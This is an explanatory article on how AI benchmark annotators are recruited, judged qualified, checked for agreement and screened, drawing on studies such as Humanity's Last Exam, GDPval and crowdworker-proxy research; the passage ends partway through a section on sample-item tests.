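# Recruiting, Checking and Informing the People Who Label AI Benchmarks

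## What annotators do for a benchmark and how they are found

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. People supply most of the parts. They write the questions, decide which answers count as correct, check one another's work and sometimes grade what the models produce. A paper that introduces a benchmark may deal with all these people, its annotators, in a single sentence on ethics. The following one is a composite, written for illustration and taken from no particular paper:

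> All annotators were qualified for the task, took part voluntarily, were informed of content and workload, and gave consent.

Each phrase makes a claim that somebody could check. "Qualified" implies that the annotators had skills relevant to the items and that someone confirmed this. "Voluntarily" implies that they could have declined without penalty, which is easier to believe of a stranger recruited through a website than of the lead author's doctoral student. "Informed of content and workload" implies that, before agreeing, they saw a text that described the material and gave a number of items or hours. "Gave consent" implies that they agreed at a particular point, and usually that there is a record of it. The evidence for these claims depends a good deal on what the annotators did and how the researchers found them.

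### One item, from draft to reference answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI put together. To submit an item (one question, with whatever a grader needs to score an answer to it), a contributor provides the question, a reference answer to be treated as correct, a written solution, a subject, and a name and institution (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Software then puts the question to several leading models of the time. A question that calls for an exact answer goes forward only if every model gets it wrong. A multiple-choice question can still go forward if one model gets it right, since that model may have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

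This filter selects for difficulty, but it also lets through questions whose reference answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to its author, who could revise it. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers whose earlier feedback had impressed them picked the questions to keep. The instructions said a first-round review should take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution that would take longer than five. At this stage, the reference answer to a research-level question was therefore largely taken on trust from the person who wrote it. The organisers knew this, and after release they invited the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions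 in full.

### Five jobs

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into production (making new material), labelling, and evaluation. A slightly finer division is useful for benchmarks, because the jobs demand different things of people and go wrong in different ways.

Some annotators write a benchmark's items, as contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* did. This often involves more than a question and an answer. For a text-to-SQL benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn a plain-language question into a database query, the writer has to supply the question, sometimes a note of background knowledge, and a query that returns the right result from that particular database (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*). An error in any of these, or a mismatch between them, spoils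 the item.

Labelling means attaching a category to material that already exists. In a 2023 project, Haber and colleagues had 14 freelancers from the marketplace Upwork read 15,000 online comments and mark whether each contained an attack, whom it targeted and what language it was in. Three people labelled each comment. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Haber and colleagues' description of this process as an example of thorough reporting. Labelling tends to involve many small decisions, and the standard agreement statistics were designed for it.

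Checkers judge items that another person or a model has drafted. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 professionals from eight fields assessed whether tasks were realistic and feasible and whether their rubrics, the lists of criteria for marking answers, were correct and complete. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. Of the 406 tasks in the final benchmark, 394 received this human feedback and only a model reviewed the other 12. The developers later changed tasks and rubrics without another round of human review, so the professionals did not necessarily see the final versions. Checking can also be a single round of comments. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level mathematics problems, the organisers invite at least one expert by email to comment on each question, and the question's author can then revise it.

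Graders judge model outputs. Their judgement matters most where no reference answer can exist, because it is then the score. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed peer reviews, some written by people and some by AI systems, of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged whether each criticism in a review was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence. This took about three hours per paper. The scientists received written guidelines and an address for questions, but no training session.

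The last job is to take the test, so that readers can compare a model's score with a human one. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biology skills relevant to biosecurity, recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, gave them up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each task they finished. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. *ABC-Bench* plots its experts' mean score, while *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two human attempts on each task, so "beating the human baseline" is a stricter standard in *TasteVal*. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text and found a human baseline in only 49, one of which stated a time limit. Unlike other annotators, people who take the test provide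 their own performance as the data, which matters for whether the law treats them as research subjects.

### Recruitment routes

The mix of annotators has changed quickly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published at the main venues for natural language processing between 2018 and 2025. Their figures cover all annotation, including training data. Crowdsourcing platforms, websites where many people do short paid tasks, supplied the annotators for 46.7% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 25.0% in 2022–2025. Between the same periods, the share done by other named groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%, and the share done by the papers' own authors rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. The share of tasks that required no special knowledge also fell, from 58.5% to 32.2%.

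Authors are the cheapest annotators to find and need the least explanation, but their time is still paid for through salaries. Kunilovskaya and colleagues first built a small benchmark of 41 papers to test how well language models could extract those figures. Twelve people worked on it, including co-authors, and the staff time cost about €6,300. Authors also know what they hope the data will show, and a lone author has no second annotator's labels to compare with their own. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) had this problem in their survey of 591 dataset papers, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. The coding scheme needed more expertise than the team could find in a second person, so the first author coded all the papers, which took over 100 hours, and then went through them again for consistency.

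Students offer expertise at a moderate price. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests whether systems can verify the claims in long AI-written research reports, recruited doctoral students through university channels and asked them to check reports on their own research questions. It paid about $30 an hour for more than 400 hours, or around $12,000 in total. The developers preferred students to professors because senior researchers in pilot audits were often less attuned to fine detail. The weakness of recruiting students is that they may depend on the person who recruits them.

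A crowdsourcing platform supplies many workers quickly. The requester, meaning the researcher or company that posts the work, never meets them, and the instructions often have to fit on the annotation screen. Klie and colleagues cite several studies in which crowdworkers matched the quality of experts on tasks that crowdworkers can do, but they also note that crowdsourced work is more likely to be unreliable and so needs more checks. Researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues reported a newer problem, workers who give the task to a language model. Requesters learn little about who a worker is from the platform alone. Haber and colleagues used Upwork to find people to label comments, and *ABC-Bench* used Upwork's screenshot feature to monitor its biologists.

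Some companies find and vet experts for researchers. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used vendors that found 49 professionals in 12 industries, with about ten years' experience on average, and vetted them with skill tests, interviews (by a recruiter or an AI) and a review of past employers. *Xpertbench* (2026) recruited its experts through a data platform and required an exam in their field, followed by a trial task that a senior annotator reviewed. Vendors give researchers access to people they could hardly have reached on their own, but they also put another organisation between researchers and annotators. If the vendor does the interviewing, the researchers know only what it tells them about the annotators' qualifications.

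An open call lets contributors come forward instead of having to be found. *Humanity's Last Exam* offered a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries responded. The pool averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, which is little money for graduate-level questions with worked solutions. Prizes went to at most 550 questions, and the rest earned only co-authorship. The drawback is that contributors have an incentive to write whatever defeats the models, and the organisers warned their reviewers that a question which merely stumps a model may test no advanced knowledge.

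### Agreement and adjudication

Whichever route they take, researchers need some way to tell whether the resulting labels are any good. The usual one is to give the same items to two or more annotators, separately, and measure agreement, meaning how often they choose the same label. The plain percentage misleads when one label is much commoner than the others, because two people who nearly always say "fine" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

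$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label.

Suppose two checkers each mark the same 100 items "fine" or "faulty". They agree on 90 items, and each marks 90 as fine. By chance they would both say "fine" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the items and both say "faulty" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so $p_e = 0.82$. Kappa is then $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44. The 90% figure is misleadingly high because most of the agreement was on fine items, while the checkers were hired to find faulty ones. Each flagged ten items, but only five were the same, so they agreed on five of the fifteen items that at least one of them flagged.

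Related measures handle more than two annotators (Fleiss' kappa) or missing labels (Krippendorff's alpha), but they can be low despite high agreement when a category is very rare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had pairs of annotators record whether a paper stated its annotators' country of origin. The pairs agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The researchers attribute the negative value to the fact that almost no paper stated the country, not to real disagreement. Cut-offs are therefore of limited help. Krippendorff treats an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, but Klie and colleagues call all such boundaries arbitrary.

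Adjudication is the step that settles a label when annotators disagree. The most common method is a majority vote. Researchers may also bring in another annotator or an expert, have the annotators talk until they reach consensus, or keep the disagreement as a spread of labels. In *BENCHCOMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for the payments industry, four practitioners reviewed 30 cases together to align their standards, divided the remaining candidates for a first pass, and then adjudicated the merged results together, accepting an item only when no issues remained. Two experts then reviewed every item that any of three leading models had answered incorrectly. This extra review can catch a wrong reference answer only if at least one of the models contradicted it.

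High agreement shows that a labelling process is repeatable, but the labels can still be wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may misread a concept in the same way or follow an unclear instruction in the same wrong direction. Jin and colleagues describe an example from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The annotators' background note equates those grades with "K-12", which in American usage includes kindergarten, so the reference query counts kindergarten pupils too. Annotators who all followed that note would agree on the wrong answer. BIRD's makers used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but Jin and colleagues still found errors, among which they count ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the 498 distinct items in its smaller development set.

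The remedy is for someone competent to inspect enough of the labels directly. The creators of TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two people or things they mention, checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Klie and colleagues report that other researchers later checked every item and found that 23.9% were wrong.

### Errors in test data

A model can often tolerate some wrong labels in its training data, and Harvey and colleagues point to work suggesting that models trained on noisy labels may even outperform those trained on cleaner ones. In a benchmark, however, a wrong reference answer lowers the scores of models that answer correctly and raises the scores of models that share the annotator's mistake. When Jin and colleagues corrected 100 sampled BIRD questions and re-ran 16 systems, one system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.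 The effect is often smaller. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that leaving out badly written multiple-choice questions moved models by at most two places in a ranking of ten. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues that when the leading systems score within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels decide their order. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), developers seldom revisit labels after release, and later benchmarks copy them with the mistakes included.

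## What makes a person qualified to label an item

A person is qualified to label an item if they have the competence or background that makes their judgement on that item worth using. Someone can therefore be qualified to label one item but not another. If a paper describes all its annotators as qualified, that may be true for some pairings of annotator and item and false for others.

The experience that qualifies a person to label an item can be quite specific. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers on Upwork to judge whether a person or a language model had written each of a set of non-fiction articles. The articles came in batches of 60, and every human article had an AI-written counterpart on the same subject. In the first batch, four annotators who never used language models, or used them only for things other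 than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to random guessing. Five annotators who often used the models in their writing work caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3%. Those five then labeled four more batches, and their majority vote was wrong on one article across all 300.

Degrees and occupations do not explain the gap. The four annotators who did no better than chance included the one with the highest degree of the nine, a writer with a professional degree or doctorate, and a copywriter who also tutored English. The successful five held bachelor's or master's degrees and worked mostly as editors, proofreaders and writers. Experience with language models explains more of the gap, but not all of it. To find four of the five, the researchers recruited ten people who frequently used the models, had edited AI-written text and had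 a professional background in writing or editing. Six of the ten failed the trial rounds. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding, since the accurate detectors it describes had also passed a test.

One of the five, a copyeditor with a master's degree, caught 87%, 100% and 93% of the AI articles in the first three batches, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% in the fourth, which came from OpenAI's o1-pro. In the fifth, for which the researchers had prompted o1-pro to write more like a person, the copyeditor caught none. The copyeditor's degree, job and experience stayed the same while the articles changed, and the researchers attributed the drop to the copyeditor's reliance on signs of informality.

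### Four stand-ins

Before hiring, researchers can seldom observe directly whether someone is qualified to label an item, so they rely on indirect signs such as degrees, job titles and seniority. A degree is evidence that someone once learned a field to a certain standard, but it does not show which parts of the field they know or how recently they used them. People with the same job title may do quite different work. A more senior person can even be a worse choice. For example, *DeepFact* preferred doctoral students to professors for checking fine detail.

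The categories papers use for annotators add to the confusion. Klie and colleagues sort annotators into experts, contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers. Only "expert" describes a person's knowledge or experience, while the others describe the terms on which they work. A doctor who freelances on Upwork is both an expert and a contractor. Readers told only that "contractors" labelled the data learn nothing about their competence.

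On crowdsourcing platforms, requesters usually judge whether workers are qualified by their approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people in the United States who had posted AI data tasks on such platforms, 46 of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three who gave a minimum approval rate set it at 95%, 98% and 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks varied more, with three requesters setting it at 50, 100 and 1,000. A worker with 98.5% approval would pass two of the three approval thresholds and miss the other, regardless of what the tasks required. The rate also depends on how fairly other requesters behaved. Rothschild and colleagues describe workers who had to take very low-paid tasks to rebuild their ratings after requesters rejected sound work.

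The interviewed requesters, most of whom pictured the workers as "the general public", relied on many other proxies, as Rothschild and colleagues call them:

- To establish who a worker was, they used English fluency, age, location and time zone. One posted tasks during working hours in the countries they wanted to reach and judged from the way people wrote whether they came from there.
- To predict how well a worker would do, they used approval rates, numbers of completed tasks and Amazon's "Master" label, for which Amazon charges extra.
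- To decide afterwards whether the work was good, they looked at typing speed, patterns in the answers, attention checks, and agreement with the majority or with answers they had prepared themselves. Some went by gut feeling.

Requesters disagreed about the Master label. One ran a cost analysis and concluded that the better results justified the surcharge. Another stopped using the label after reading on a forum that ordinary filters would find the same workers. A third avoided it because Masters seemed to be an elite and the project needed a broad cross-section.

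Rothschild and colleagues conclude that the proxies are neither reliable (different requesters measure the same quality in different ways) nor valid (nobody has shown that they measure it at all). The interviews support the claim about reliability well, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that proxies damage the data. Students on a graduate course did most of the interviewing and found many of the participants through their own contacts, and nobody compared the labels of workers who passed a filter with those of workers who failed it. The tasks also included making training data, although the filters would work the same way for a benchmark. Some of the proxies do look counterproductive. For example, a requester who rejects suspiciously fast work may be excluding the people with the most practice.

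Membership of a demographic group is the most disputed stand-in for qualification, because for some kinds of item it is close to being the qualification itself.

### Facts and judgements

Some items have an answer that is correct whoever gives it. The boiling point of a compound is like this, and so is the output of a piece of code. For such items an annotator is useful to the extent that they are likely to be right, and their identity matters only through its effect on that likelihood. Other items call for a judgement: is this reply polite, is this joke offensive, which of these two poems is better? For these the reference answer is a summary of how some population of people responds. If $G$ is the population, it can be written as

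$$r(i, G) = \text{the share of } G \text{ who would apply the label to item } i$$

Because the formula includes the population, changing the annotators changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose that 80% of one group and 30% of everyone else find a comment offensive. If members of the group make up a tenth of the annotators, about $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 35\%$ will call it offensive, and a majority vote will label it harmless. If they make up half, the figure is 55% and the label flips. A model that predicted the first label would be marked wrong under the second, even though no annotator made a mistake.

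Harvey and colleagues draw a related distinction among five sources of annotation problems. Error means that the annotator did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity is a gap in the instructions, and impossibility is a gap in the data, such as a photograph too blurred to classify. Subjectivity means that the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. The fifth source, identity, bears most directly on qualification. It means that the label is unsuitable because of who gave it. In their example, a language model supplies ratings for a task meant to collect human preferences. Those ratings would be unsuitable even if every one matched what a person would have chosen.

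Developers can change whether an item has one correct label or records annotators' opinions by changing the instructions. *Web(er) of Hate*, a 2025 survey of hate-speech datasets, uses a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022. Prescriptive guidelines give annotators a rule to apply, so a single correct label makes sense. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, and a single label discards the differences between them. Many developers want one label regardless. Of the datasets in the survey, 48 take a simple majority and nine drop the items on which annotators disagreed. More than half, 78 datasets, do not report the annotators' demographics, so a reader cannot tell which population the majority came from.

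How much an annotator's background matters depends heavily on the task. *NUTMEG* (2025), which proposes a way to separate disagreement between groups from carelessness, cites a 2022 finding by Sap and colleagues that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists gender, race, age and political orientation among the influences on labels in socially charged tasks. For judgements of word similarity, or of whether one sentence follows from another, it reports that demographic attributes do not consistently explain the differences between annotators. It also cites work by Davani and colleagues in which people's moral values influenced their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. A developer who balances annotators only by region may therefore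 miss differences in moral values that affect offensiveness labels more.

The level of agreement also doesn't show whether groups differ. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives figures for several datasets. Ratings of toxic comments had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27, and demographics, especially age, strongly predicted the ratings. Ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe had almost the same alpha, 0.24, but demographics predicted little. Politeness ratings had the highest agreement, 0.44, and race had a strong effect on them. Low agreement can come from differences between groups, differences between individuals within every group, or careless answers.

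*Beyond Consensus* cites research from 2025 in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people disagree with themselves that often, some of the disagreement between any two people is noise rather than a difference in perspective. Developers can measure this inconsistency by giving annotators some items twice, but they rarely do. According to Harvey and colleagues, 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report measuring it.

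### Hard cases

A physicist reviewing a question from outside their own branch of physics can spot an algebra error, an inconsistent unit or a badly posed question, but may not know that a result from last year contradicts the reference answer. The nearest evidence comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which compared two groups of researchers who assessed long AI-written reports: near-experts, who had a general grounding in the area, and deep experts, whose own work closely matched the topic. On whether the answer was relevant, human agreement with the automatic scores was 43.3% among near-experts and 54.7% among deep experts. On whether the citations sufficiently covered the claims, agreement was lower among deep experts, apparently because people who know a literature have firmer expectations of what a report should cite. The language model that acted as judge was closer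 overall to the near-experts. The study had no independent answer key, so it cannot show which group was right, but it shows that a general researcher is an imperfect substitute for a specialist. The physicist is therefore qualified to check part of the item, and a review form could allow for this by asking about the algebra separately from the claim about the literature.

Whether a doctor is qualified to label a question about a rare disease depends on the task and the working conditions. European Union law counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than five people in 10,000, so a family doctor with 2,000 patients would expect to have at most one with any given rare disease. Even a large panel may include few doctors who have treated it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries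 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations covering 26 specialties. If the doctors were spread evenly, that would be about ten per specialty, and few of the ten would have treated any particular rare condition. A doctor who can consult the literature and has an hour to spend is probably qualified to check a reference answer about a rare disease, while the same doctor working from memory for three minutes is not. Doctors also need a way to decline a question, and developers should not rely on them to feel unsure when they ought to decline. In the experiment on AI-written text, the four annotators who were guessing rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, against 4.39 for the five who could do the task.

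Being a native speaker is itself part of the qualification only when an item is about how native speakers react, as with slang or a pun. Some of the requesters whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed wanted only native speakers, and others accepted anyone who lived in an English-speaking country. Neither rule tests whether a person understands English well enough for the item. An engineer who has worked in English for twenty years can check a question about bridge loads as well as a native speaker can. Translation requires knowledge of two languages, because the annotator has to understand the source text and judge the target text. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) compared translators with other people, and required the others to be native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language. A reader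 with the opposite profile might be better at judging whether a translation has kept the meaning but worse at judging whether it sounds natural.

The hate-speech label from outside the targeted group is the hardest case, because three different items hide behind the same label:

1. "Does this post break the platform's written rule?" is close to a question of fact. An outsider who knows the rule and understands the vocabulary can answer it.
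2. "Would members of the group find this insulting?" is a question about other people. An outsider can only guess at the answer, although a well-informed guess may be good.
3. "Do you find this offensive?" has no outsiders, since everybody is the authority on their own reaction. What matters is whose reactions the developer set out to measure.

Group membership helps most with the second item, but does not settle it. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) points to earlier work in which annotators with lived experience of a topic saw the texts differently from graduate students without it. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which deals with reclaimed slurs that members of a targeted community use among themselves, stresses that attitudes vary within each community. It argues for going beyond a simple division into insiders and outsiders. Since members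 of a group disagree, a single annotator gives only one of their views, and the developer still has to decide how many members to ask and which ones.

### Pooling and its limits

Several cheaper people might replace one expensive expert. The classic test is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which used 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated for emotions such as anger and joy. Ten paid Mechanical Turk workers rated each headline for each emotion. Each person's score was the correlation between their ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. Over the six emotions, a single expert scored 0.58 on average and a single worker 0.42. Averaging the ratings of four workers raised the score to 0.59, which matched one expert. The number of workers needed varied by emotion, from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for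 surprise. For fear, even ten workers together (0.69) fell short of one expert (0.71). All 7,000 ratings cost two dollars at the prices of the time.

A little algebra explains why pooling works for some tasks and not for others. Suppose each annotator's rating equals the true value, plus a bias $b$ that all the annotators share, plus personal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent from one annotator to the next. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ ratings is then

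$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding annotators reduces the noise in the labels but not the bias. The workers who rated headlines were evidently noisy but not far off on average, except perhaps on fear.

Translation turned out differently, and the best evidence comes from when people first asked whether machine translation had caught up with human translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a comparison by Castilho and colleagues, covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. People without training in translation may not notice subtle differences. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-scored the leading entries from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. Professional translators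 and crowdworkers rated the same output on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error, up to five per sentence, and graded each as major or minor.

For Chinese to English, the competition's own crowdworkers had placed one of the human translations last of the nine entries they scored. Both groups of professionals placed it second, behind the other human translation. For English to German, the crowd rated all ten entries as good, with average scores from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings for each segment and only one from the crowd, which would make the crowd's scores noisier. But noise cannot explain the leniency, which is the shared bias in the formula and would have remained with ten times as many crowdworkers. The professionals' judgment is more credible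 because the two groups of six had no members in common and used different methods, yet produced almost the same ranking.

Pooling labels looks even less promising for the four annotators who could not recognise AI-written text. They were right on about 52% of the articles. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five such people would be right about 54% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 66%. Their mistakes were probably not independent, since Russell and colleagues report that the four tended to take fancy vocabulary and a neutral tone as signs of AI. Pooling did help the five experts, who individually caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles. Their majority vote caught 99% and wrongly flagged no human articles.

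### How benchmark developers define an expert

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more demanding selection processes. The benchmark is OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with tasks such as drafting a legal memo or designing a factory layout. The professionals who supplied the tasks could also become reviewers. ExpertQA and SurveyLens, which cover a range of academic and professional fields, used simpler selection rules.

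| Benchmark | Who counts as an expert | How the developers chose among them | Pay | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues | At least 4 years in the occupation (average 14), with a record of recognition, promotion and management | Video interview, background check, training and quiz; under 10% of applicants contributed | "Well compensated"; no figure | Skilled people who never moved into management |
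| *ExpertQA* (2023) | Formal education in the field and at least 3 years' work in it | Recruitment on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific; 484 people from 26 countries | $15 an hour, with bonuses for longer work | Which part of the field the person knows |
| *SurveyLens* (2026) | Holds, or is completing, a PhD in the discipline | 30 people for 10 disciplines, some through the researchers' own networks | Local hourly rates for some, nothing for others | Subfields: physics, biology and psychology have one expert each |

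All three rules are about the person, so each is a proxy for the ability to label well. Years in a job are evidence of practical skill and a doctorate is evidence of research training, but neither would have identified the five people who could recognise AI-written text. In SurveyLens, which tests automatic writing of literature surveys, one physicist represents all of physics.

Pay can be compared only roughly. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the value of each GDPval task by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage for the occupation. The average task is valued at $391 and takes 8.6 hours, which comes to about $45 an hour, three times ExpertQA's rate. They add that this method probably understates what people as experienced as theirs would cost. A benchmark that pays $15 an hour and requires three years of professional work will presumably attract professionals who find that rate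 worthwhile, and they may differ from other professionals in country and field.

Some developers also test whether people with the right credentials do good work. *Xpertbench* selected partly by affiliation, and about 61% of its contributors belong to China's leading universities and research institutions. After an exam, it gave candidates a trial task with the same instructions as the real work and dropped those whose results were weak or inconsistent. GDPval admitted people on the basis of their CVs. Its researchers first read all the submitted tasks themselves, then promoted to reviewer the people whose tasks were consistently good.

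### Does more expertise always give better labels?

Many developers seem to reason that experts know more, so their labels are better, so a benchmark should use the most expert people it can afford. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The item has a correct answer, whoever gives it.
2. The more expertise a person has, the likelier they are to give that answer.
3. Developers can tell who has more expertise.
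4. Money spent on expertise improves the labels more than the same money spent on anything else.

Matters of judgement, unlike questions of fact, have no single correct answer, and experts' work involves more judgement than developers tend to allow. In GDPval, professionals compared two pieces of work for the same task without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. Two graders from the same occupation agreed 71% of the time, on a scale where a tie counts as half. Two people choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts, all among its authors and two of them senior professors of communication, rate conversations for empathy, giving 1,050 ratings each. They disagreed often enough, and for good enough reasons, that the researchers declined to treat expert labels as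 the truth. Instead, the researchers tested whether crowdworkers and language models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

The best supported of the four premises is that expertise makes a correct answer more likely, provided the expertise is in what the item requires. Translators judge translations better than crowdworkers do, and people who edit AI-written text recognise it better than people who don't. But beyond a certain point, the evidence that more expertise helps is thin. The comparison of near-experts and deep experts found that their judgements differed, but did not establish that the deep experts were more accurate. The copyeditor who could not recognise o1-pro had more relevant experience than most people, yet did worse than chance on that batch's AI articles.

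The weakest premise is that developers can tell who has more expertise. Degrees, job titles and approval rates are only proxies for expertise, and ranking people by them can fail badly. Only four of ten people with exactly the right background passed the trials for recognising AI text. The fix is to test candidates on items like the real ones, which costs money and requires some items whose answers the developers already trust.

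Money is sometimes better spent on clearer guidelines than on expert annotators. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model at labelling opinions in text. Expert annotation was best, but experts were so scarce that their dataset had a single annotator and covered only part of the work, so agreement between experts could not be measured. The students and crowdworkers, most of whom had little or no annotation experience, misread some instructions in systematic ways. The researchers attribute these errors to the wording of the guidelines, and revising guidelines costs less than hiring specialists.

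A group of ordinary people can also catch an expert's mistake. In another experiment, Snow and colleagues spent $1.76 to have ten workers decide whether "president" in each of 177 passages meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The workers' majority matched the expert label on all but one passage, which began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The expert label for that passage was head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose a different meaning.

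## How screening tests work and what they let through

Screening is any filter that a requester applies before the main work begins. On a crowdsourcing platform, annotators may need a minimum approval rate and number of past tasks, and they may have to pass an English check and a test on sample items, then complete a round of training. Some requesters keep testing during the work by mixing in gold questions, which are items with known answers. All these filters admit some people who will label badly and turn away some who would have labelled well.

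### Approval rates and past tasks

Thresholds cost a requester nothing, because the platform keeps the figures and applies the cut-off automatically. Rothschild and colleagues doubted that such proxies measure the quality of work, but there is some evidence for approval rates. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) sorted Mechanical Turk workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, and gave two jobs to about 15 people from each group.

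In one job, workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word document. Among workers with approval rates below 99%, fewer than a quarter reached the score that Kummerfeld counted as a good effort, however many tasks they had done before. Among workers at 99% or above, the share who did well rose with the number of past tasks. In the other job, workers rated how positive or negative ten short texts were. Those below 99% did badly again, but among those at 99% or above, the least and most experienced did better than those in between. The pattern at 99% or above is uncertain because each group had only 15 workers. If 60% of some kind of worker can do a job well, a sample of 15 can easily show 45% or 75%. The drop below 99% is more convincing because it appeared in both jobs.

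Workers who meet the thresholds may still not read the instructions. For *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries of documents. They admitted only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Their test included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and choose particular answers. Of the 200 workers who took the test, 62 failed this check. In a later experiment, 276 workers who had met the thresholds but taken no test rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08, barely better than chance.

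### Checks on English

Many requesters filter workers by country instead of testing their English, which can let through workers who don't write it fluently. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, admitted workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada with at least 1,000 approved tasks and 98% approval. They asked some of them to write reading-comprehension questions and explain the reasoning behind each answer. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and over half of those were in non-fluent English.

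A direct test works better if it uses the kind of English the job requires. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents HAMLET, a benchmark of how well models understand whole novels. Its Mechanical Turk workers had to decide whether a summary contained a given fact and whether a passage from the book supported a given sentence. Their English test consisted of similar decisions, so it checked language and task together, which a general grammar and vocabulary exam would not have done.

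### A test on sample items

EgoNormia (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model being tested has to choose the most appropriate thing to do next. A language model drafted the answer options, so the researchers needed people to check them.

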